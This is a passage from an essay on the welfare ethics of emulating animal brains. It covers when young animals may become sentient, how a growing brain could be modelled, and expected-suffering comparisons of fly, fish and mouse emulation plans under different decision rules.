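| 21 to 22 days | Adult pattern | Leaves its mother at weaning | Marked |

These measurements agree well with one another, but they mostly track the cortex. An EEG picks up little activity deeper in the brain. Mellor and colleagues treat connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station beneath it, as a requirement for consciousness. They acknowledge Merker's view that the midbrain is enough, but call it speculation. If he is right, a pup with a flat EEG could still feel pain.

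We also can't tell from the pattern of development when experience begins. In an experiment Birch describes, Trujillo and colleagues grew small clumps of human cortex in a dish for ten months. The clumps began to produce bursts of activity, and a program trained on the EEGs of premature babies could estimate the clumps' ages with moderate accuracy. Cortical tissue can therefore go through some of the same electrical changes without a brainstem or a body, and probably without feeling anything. Mellor and colleagues also count both kinds of sleep as unconscious, though people often dream in one of them.

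Some official guidance doesn't follow their timetable. RSPCA Australia's *At what stage of development do animals become sentient?* cites guidelines from the state of Victoria that treat mouse and rat fetuses as possibly able to feel pain from the 15th day of pregnancy, several days before birth. The European Union, New Zealand and Queensland have also moved to protect fetuses late in pregnancy.

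An emulated fetus from a species born mature might be awake when the real animal would have slept until birth. Animal Ethics' *The development of sentience in juvenile animals* notes that fetal lambs become more active when experimenters raise their oxygen supply. A modeller might wake the emulated animal by leaving out low oxygen and adenosine, perhaps because they seemed irrelevant to the wiring.

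### Operating on newborn babies

Doctors once held similar doubts about human babies and acted on them. Birch recounts the case of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who had hours of chest surgery in the 1980s with a paralysing drug but no anaesthetic. The anaesthetist later told his mother that he had been too sick for powerful anaesthetics, and that in any case nobody had shown her that premature babies feel pain. Lawson's mother discovered that the practice was common and campaigned to change it.

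At about the same time, K. J. S. Anand, a doctoral student at Oxford, compared newborns who had surgery under light anaesthesia with those who had it under deep anaesthesia. Under light anaesthesia, the newborns' stress response was three to five times as great as an adult's. Anand and a colleague admitted that such evidence could not show whether the babies felt anything. Two American medical associations nevertheless recommended anaesthesia for newborns in 1987.

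The doctors' doubts were understandable, and some feared that anaesthetics would kill the babies. But a massive stress response is also dangerous, and later research linked pain and stress in newborns to lasting developmental problems. Even sceptics therefore had a reason to treat newborns for pain. A team that let an emulated pup grow up would have a similar reason to give it virtual painkillers, since early distress might distort the adult brain the team was trying to produce.

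Birch describes a similar change in the views of Stuart Derbyshire, who also took part in the dispute over fish. In the 1990s Derbyshire rejected the idea of fetal pain, and in 2007 he told a British parliamentary committee that a fetus could not be conscious, partly because he believed experience depended on life after birth. By 2020 he and John Bockmann thought that a human fetus might feel pain from about 12 weeks. Many scientists still think fetal pain is impossible before 24 weeks, by which time the cortex is more mature.

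Given such disagreements, Birch would begin discussing precautions at the earliest date supported by credible evidence. For humans, he puts this at the start of the second trimester, when the midbrain may already be working. He doesn't set a date for mice, but the same rule would favour one closer to the Victorian guidelines than to Mellor's 10 to 12 days. An emulated week-old mouse would then need safeguards, even if it probably felt nothing.

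### Modelling a brain that is still growing

Blue Brain's modellers based their reconstruction of rat cortex on animals about two weeks old. They used recordings from slices of living tissue, and slices from young animals are easier to work with because their neurons survive cutting better and they contain less of the fatty insulation that makes older tissue hard to see through. By Mellor's timetable, a rat of this age is just becoming conscious. The rats' age mattered little for a piece of cortex without a brainstem, but a whole brain built from similar data would copy an animal partway through becoming conscious.

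Growth hardly affects an emulation of a young brain that runs for a few seconds. If the emulation runs for days, the modeller must either simulate growth or keep the animal at one age. Keeping it at one age is difficult because learning and growth both strengthen, add and remove synapses, so a program that blocks growth may also block learning. It might also leave a pup permanently dependent on an absent mother. Young rats call for their mothers when separated, and an emulated pup would presumably need warmth, milk and company in its virtual world.

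Simulating growth requires rules for how each connection changes with age and experience, and the worm is a good place to look for them. In 2021 Daniel Witvliet and colleagues published brain maps of eight worms of different ages, from hatching to adulthood. The number of synapses rose roughly sixfold. The central decision-making circuits stayed much the same, while the pathways for sensation and movement changed considerably. A team could start a model from the hatchling's map and test whether it grew to resemble the adult's. The match would never be exact, because the maps come from different worms.

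Fly larvae are easier, at least until metamorphosis. Winding and colleagues report that a larva's neurons grow but keep receiving the same share of their synapses from each partner. A neuron with 100 synapses, 20 of them from one partner, might later have 500, with 100 from that partner. In a model like Shiu's, where every synapse has the same fixed strength, that partner's input would become five times as strong. But in the animal, the receiving cell has also grown and takes more current to excite. A modeller could correct for this by reducing the strength of each synapse as the larva grows.

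Growing an emulation to adulthood would also take a lot of subject-time. A mouse needs about eight weeks to mature, which is about as long as 8,000 ten-minute runs. An error made in the first week could affect everything that followed, and the team might not discover it until the mouse had grown up.

### What carries over to the adult

Metamorphosis rebuilds much of the fly's brain. Most of the adult's neurons are new, and many of the larva's lose their old branches and grow different ones. The larva already contains some of the new cells in dormant form. James Truman and colleagues reported in 2023 that some neurons leave the learning centre and join other circuits. The team found no connections in that centre that could carry a memory from larva to adult. But other experiments suggest that some insects, including certain moths, remember things they learned as larvae.

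A team that had emulated a larva would therefore have to fit most of the adult's connections from scratch. It could still reuse what it had learned about fly neurons, such as how their ion channels work and whether glutamate excites or inhibits them. That knowledge might prevent quite a lot of failed runs of the adult emulation, but a team could learn much of it from small pieces of the adult brain.

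Mice change more gradually, so values fitted to a pup should be a better starting point for an adult, though some would still be badly wrong. For example, GABA, the main chemical that inhibits neurons in adult mammals, can excite them in newborn rodents. An adult emulation with the pup's response to GABA would probably have seizures, because GABA would excite neurons it should inhibit.

Young mammals may also be worse at controlling pain. In adult rats, the brainstem can either strengthen or weaken pain signals in the spinal cord. In 2009, Gareth Hathway and colleagues found that stimulating one part of the brainstem in rats up to three weeks old only strengthened these signals. If a pup can feel pain, an injury might therefore hurt it more than it would hurt an adult.

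This could remove most of the benefit of starting with pups. Suppose someone thinks Mellor's account has a 60 per cent chance of being right and that, if it is wrong, a week-old mouse is as likely to be sentient as an adult, at 95 per cent. They should then give the pup a 38 per cent chance of being sentient. If sentient pups and adults would suffer equally in each run, a laboratory that makes 1,000 pup runs must avoid more than 400 adult runs of the same length to reduce expected suffering. If poor pain control makes the pups' runs twice as painful, it must avoid more than 800.

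## Comparing whole sequences under different assumptions

The table below uses illustrative figures to compare seven plans for an emulation project. In every plan, runs last equally long and produce the same share of each animal's worst suffering, and every emulation is equally likely to share its animal's sentience. The plans therefore differ only in the number of runs, the probability of sentience and the capacity to suffer. The probabilities of sentience are 0.3 for flies, 0.5 for fish and 0.95 for mice. A score of 1 represents one run of a mouse that is certain to be sentient.

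| Plan | Fly's capacity 0.002 of a mouse's | 0.01 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mouse runs only | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| 100,000 fly runs, then 300 mouse runs | 345 | 585 | 30,285 |
| 100,000 fly runs, then 800 mouse runs | 820 | 1,060 | 30,760 |
| 10 million fly runs, then 300 mouse runs | 6,285 | 30,285 | 3,000,285 |
| 100,000 fly, 10,000 fish, then 200 mouse runs | 260 | 540 | 35,190 |
| 10,000 fish runs, then 400 mouse runs | 390 | 430 | 5,380 |
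| 100,000 worm runs, then stop | 14 | 68 | 6,800 |

Fish and worms have the same capacity to suffer as flies in each column, and the worm's probability of sentience is Duffy's mean of 0.068.

### When the fly and fish stages pay

If 100,000 fly runs reduce the number of mouse runs from 1,000 to 300, the mice add 285 to expected suffering and the flies add 60, 300 or 30,000, depending on the column. Starting with flies then reduces the total by almost two-thirds in the first column and by more than a third in the second, but makes it 32 times as high in the last.

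A 70 per cent cut in mouse runs is very optimistic, since 10 to 35 per cent seemed a reasonable range for failed runs alone. With a 20 per cent cut, as in the third row, the fly stage still helps slightly if a fly's capacity is 0.002 of a mouse's but does harm if it is 0.01. At the higher capacity, 100,000 fly runs would have to prevent at least 316 mouse runs to break even.

The number of fly runs matters as much as the number of mice spared. Even with the optimistic cut, the fly stage no longer has a net benefit beyond about 1.1 million runs in the first column, 222,000 in the second and 2,200 in the third. A laboratory could exceed the first two limits by fitting many versions of a model, and if it published the emulation, the public could run it more than 10 million times.

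These limits apply to runs of equal length. If fly runs last one second and mouse runs last ten minutes, a million fly runs contain as much subject-time as about 1,700 mouse runs, and the limits rise 600-fold.

Adding 10,000 fish runs avoids another 100 mouse runs, or 95 units of expected suffering. This reduces total expected suffering only if a fish's capacity to suffer is below 0.019 of a mouse's. Linear weighting by neuron count gives a zebrafish larva 0.0014, well below that limit. Square-root weighting gives it 0.038, so the fish stage adds 190 units to avoid 95. The 0.5 probability of sentience may be too high for such a young fish. At the 0.27 used in the earlier example, the limit rises to 0.035.

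A team could also skip flies and start with fish. The sixth row shows the results if fish alone would reduce the mouse runs to 400, on the assumption that fish have much more in common with mice than flies do. In the middle column, dropping the fly stage avoids 300 units of fly suffering but requires 200 extra mouse runs, which add 190 units. The team might need more fish runs without practice on flies, but it could make 32,000 extra fish runs before losing this advantage. In the first column, keeping the fly stage is better because flies add so little expected suffering.

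Stopping at the worm gives the lowest score in the first two columns. Its score in the last column is based on the assumption that a worm can suffer as intensely as a mouse, which few people would accept. But researchers would learn little about mammals from a worm project, and it would have few medical uses.

Stopping after emulating flies and fish might be a better compromise. That project would score 350 in the middle column. It could still help show which biological details an emulation needs, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues recommend small animals.

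A project that runs no emulations causes no suffering. If suffering were all that mattered, nobody should emulate anything that might be sentient, so any case for going ahead has to include the benefits.

### Monkeys and humans

Hardly anyone doubts that both mice and monkeys can suffer, so the probability of sentience makes almost no difference when a team decides whether to emulate mice before monkeys. If their worst pains are equally intense, each mouse run has to prevent about one monkey run of the same length to break even. This is much harder to achieve than with flies, where avoiding one mouse run could offset hundreds of fly runs.

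Researchers should learn more about monkeys from emulating mice than about mice from emulating flies, because mice and monkeys both have a layered cortex and similar hormones. But computing costs would probably keep the number of monkey runs small. If a team planned only 50, the mouse runs could prevent at most 50 monkey runs, however much the team learned from them. That would not justify 1,000 mouse runs unless monkeys suffered far more in each run.

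Lessons from emulating flies could help at every later stage. A fly stage that causes slightly more suffering than it prevents in mice might still reduce suffering overall if it also prevents enough in monkeys and humans. Counting all the later stages also makes the fly stage look worse if success with flies makes those stages more likely.

An emulated human could report its pain, which an emulated mouse could not, so researchers might find some defects sooner. But if a defect affected speech, the emulated human could not tell them, and it might also suffer from months of memories and dread its future.

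### Whether early success hastens the mouse stage

Birch expects researchers who succeed with the worm to "press on to larger and more complex nervous systems", including those of flies, zebrafish and mice. Eon Systems already intends to move from flies to larger brains. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross says in M2now's *Flies In The Machine* that the company is collecting data for a mouse emulation, which would prepare the way for a human one. According to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), Eon was also raising money for this work and treating its fly emulation as a proof of concept.

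Eon's fly was only a simulation, so a good demonstration can attract money for work on mice before anyone has learned what a faithful fly emulation would teach. The fly's map has attracted money too. The Transmitter reports a $19 million effort to bring the imaging technology behind it to other areas of biology.

Some work on mammals would happen anyway, since funders backed large mouse projects years before the adult fly map was finished. The acceleration is therefore probably smaller than Eon's plans alone suggest, but it doesn't have to be large to matter. If a mouse project has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead without any fly work, its expected score is 475. In the middle column of the table, with the optimistic cut to 300 mouse runs, the fly stage reduces suffering only if the chance of the mouse project going ahead after fly work is below 61 per cent. With the cut to 800 runs, that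 chance must be below 55 per cent even in the first column.

If a mouse project was certain to happen, doing it earlier would not by itself change the total. There would be less time to develop safeguards, but computing would also cost more, and the project might make fewer runs.

Early emulations could also persuade people not to run later ones. An emulated fly might tend a virtual wound or learn to avoid the place where it was harmed, and funders might then decide not to risk the same experiments on emulated mice. With a fly's capacity at 0.01, the fly stage that reduces mouse runs only to 800 adds suffering if the mouse stage always follows, but it reduces expected suffering if there is more than about a 15 per cent chance that the results lead people to cancel the mouse stage.

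A chance that high seems optimistic without some agreement in advance. Birch expects people to dismiss signs of sentience in emulated insects. By the time a fly emulation works, its makers will also have staff, investors and plans to emulate mice.

Funders could make stopping more likely by deciding beforehand which results would halt the mouse stage, and by withholding funding for that stage until independent reviewers have examined the fly emulations. This would fit Birch's "run-ahead principle" that regulation should anticipate the risks of credible future technology.

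### Replacing living laboratory animals

The main ethical benefit of emulation is that it might spare living animals. Sandberg describes a perfect computer copy of an animal as the ideal laboratory animal, but his rule that the copy be treated like the real animal would limit what researchers could do to it.

Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, suggests that some digital creatures may need something like the "three Rs" of animal research. Replacement means using methods that avoid animals, reduction means using fewer animals, and refinement means causing them less pain. If a laboratory used thousands of emulated mice in place of one living mouse and gave them no pain relief, it could improve on replacement but do worse on reduction and refinement.

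Replacing animal experiments with emulations reduces expected suffering only if each experiment takes few enough runs. If an emulated mouse has a 50 per cent chance of being as sentient as a real mouse, the expected suffering is equal at two runs, each as long and painful as the original experiment.

The possible gain is still very large because experiments on living animals can last a long time. A week contains 1,008 ten-minute periods. If each mouse run in the table lasts ten minutes, sparing one living mouse a week of pain would offset all 1,000 runs in the mice-only plan, assuming equal average pain. This would hold even if emulated mice were certain to be as sentient as real ones. A team that spared hundreds of living mice could therefore justify a lot of development work.

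An emulated brain could replace only some experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians hope to use emulations to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders faster than they can in living subjects. But an emulation can't show whether a drug damages the liver or shrinks a tumour. Building one would also require recordings from living mice, whose suffering should count against the project.

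An emulation that reliably predicted whether a new painkiller works would have to reproduce the processes on which painkillers act, so it might be one of the emulations most likely to feel pain. Researchers could perhaps avoid this by modelling only the nerves and spinal cord, but such a model would tell them little about how unpleasant the pain is.

Birch welcomes the prospect of replacing living animals but warns that researchers could cause an "explosion of suffering" by experimenting on emulations without limit. A living mouse needs space, food and staff time, which restrict how many a laboratory can use. Once researchers have a working emulation and enough computing power, another run costs very little.

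Extending existing animal law to emulations would not necessarily prevent this. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice most often used in research, so emulated ones could be excluded too. He suggests letting people sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep some of the damages, but notes that this would give them a financial interest in the abuse.

The benefits also affect the argument about acceleration. Laboratories might have little reason to switch to emulated flies, because real flies are cheap and have little legal protection. Most of the benefit would come from emulating mice. A fly project that hastened mouse emulation could reduce suffering if emulated mice replaced painful experiments, but would increase it if they only added new experiments to the old ones.

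### How the decision rule changes the ranking

People who agree on every number may still prefer different plans. The next table compares four plans that end with mice: mice only, flies then mice, fish then mice, and flies then fish then mice. It uses the cuts to 300, 400 and 200 mouse runs for the last three plans, respectively, with the scores in brackets.

| Rule | Best plan | Worst plan |
|---|---|---|
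| Least expected suffering, fly's capacity certainly 0.01 | Fish, mice (430) | Mice only (950) |
| Least expected suffering, with a 10% chance that capacities are equal | Fish, mice (909) | Flies, fish, mice (3,893) |
| Ignore animals with less than a 40% chance of sentience | Flies, fish, mice (240) | Mice only (950) |
| Least suffering if capacities are equal | Mice only (950) | Flies, fish, mice (35,190) |

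The second row assumes a 40 per cent chance that a fly's capacity is 0.002 of a mouse's, a 50 per cent chance that it is 0.01 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1. The third row assumes that it is 0.01 of a mouse's.

Minimising expected suffering takes into account both the probability and the amount of harm. Someone who applied this rule to many independent decisions would probably cause less suffering than someone who ignored either factor. But the result can depend on a possibility they consider very unlikely. With the probabilities in the second row, the average capacity of a fly is about 0.106 of a mouse's. The flies-then-mice plan would score 3,459, far more than the mice-only plan, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that it involves less suffering. A 1 or 2 per cent chance that flies and mice have equal capacities would be enough to reverse the ranking.

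A more serious objection is that the ranking can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose the same person measures everything in units of a fly's worst suffering instead of a mouse's. A mouse's capacity is then 500, 100 or 1, with an average of about 250. The mice-only plan scores about 238,000, and the flies-then-mice plan scores about 101,000. This reverses the ranking, although none of the person's beliefs has changed.

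Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem. Measuring in mouse units treats the mouse's suffering as known and the fly's as uncertain, while measuring in fly units does the reverse. Mouse units seem more reasonable because a mouse's brain is more like ours than a fly's is, so we have a better idea of how badly a mouse can suffer. But the choice of unit depends on our judgement about which animal we understand better, which can't be derived from the calculation itself.

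A probability threshold avoids some of these difficulties. A laboratory might protect only animals with at least a 40 per cent chance of sentience, the lower bound of "realistic possibility" on a scale used by British government analysts. Such a rule is easy to follow and prevents remote possibilities, such as sentient plants, from dominating every decision. The laboratory would count mice and fish but ignore flies, so the sequence of flies then mice would score 285 whether it made 100,000 fly runs or 10 million.

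Birch thinks that 40 per cent is too high a threshold for a realistic possibility and that any single threshold would be arbitrary. With a threshold of 25 per cent, the flies would count in full. If the laboratory applied the 40 per cent threshold to emulations with a 50 per cent chance of sharing their animal's sentience, even the fish would not be counted.

Ignoring everything below a threshold can also be reckless when a precaution takes little effort. Bostrom imagines two exterminators about to fumigate a sealed building when one hears what might be somebody knocking. The other asks whether it could have been the wind and, since the first isn't certain, tells him to start. Checking would take them a few minutes, and limiting the number of fly runs might be just as easy for a laboratory.

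People who give extra weight to the worst outcomes would look mainly at the last column of the first table. Metzinger thinks it unethical to risk an explosion of artificial suffering whose size nobody can calculate. Birch compares this to having the chance, in the 1950s, to stop the breeding and intensive farming of very fast-growing chickens, when preventing that suffering would have been far easier than reversing it is now. The comparison suits small-brain emulations well, because nobody could recall a fly emulation once it had been published and copied to thousands of private computers.

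If the worst outcome means the largest possible total suffering, this rule favours emulating only mice over any plan that begins with flies. But that means accepting 700 extra runs of mice, which almost certainly can suffer, to avoid a harm that depends on two uncertain claims about flies. The worst outcome could also mean the worst suffering of any individual. Someone who cares most about that might want as few mouse runs as possible, because a mouse's worst pain is probably more intense than a fly's. They would favour starting with flies and fish.

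Birch's own approach is to ask whether a precaution is proportionate. He would have a citizens' panel apply four tests:

- The measure must be permissible in principle, which rules out violations of basic human rights.
- It must be adequate, meaning that it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if that is impossible, as far as any permissible measure can.
- It must be reasonably necessary, with no costs beyond those needed to make it adequate.
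- It must be consistent with the treatment of similar cases, unless there is a good reason for the difference, and must not create a serious new threat.

A rule that required laboratories to start with flies would probably fail the adequacy test, because it would still allow 10 million fly runs. A ban on emulating any animal that might be sentient would be adequate, but it could fail the other tests, because a limit on runs might be enough with fewer drawbacks. A ban might also prolong experiments on living mice or, as Chomanski warns, encourage a black market. A panel might instead accept a fly project with a fixed limit on runs, no public release and independent review before any work on mice. In the middle column of the first table, limiting the fly runs to 100,000 instead of 10 million lowers the score from 30,285 to 585, a much larger change than any reordering of the stages achieves.

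The best argument for this approach is that people can agree on such a limit without agreeing on the probability that flies are sentient or on how many flies matter as much as one mouse. The main objection is that it doesn't rank the plans. Two panels could hear the same evidence and accept different levels of risk, and their members might dismiss emulated insects as readily as Birch expects everyone else to. Chomanski also doubts that voters would care enough to find out whether laws protecting emulations worked. Birch's panel could partly overcome this problem, since its members might spend a day on each test with experts to answer their questions, but somebody would still have to check that laboratories obeyed the limits.
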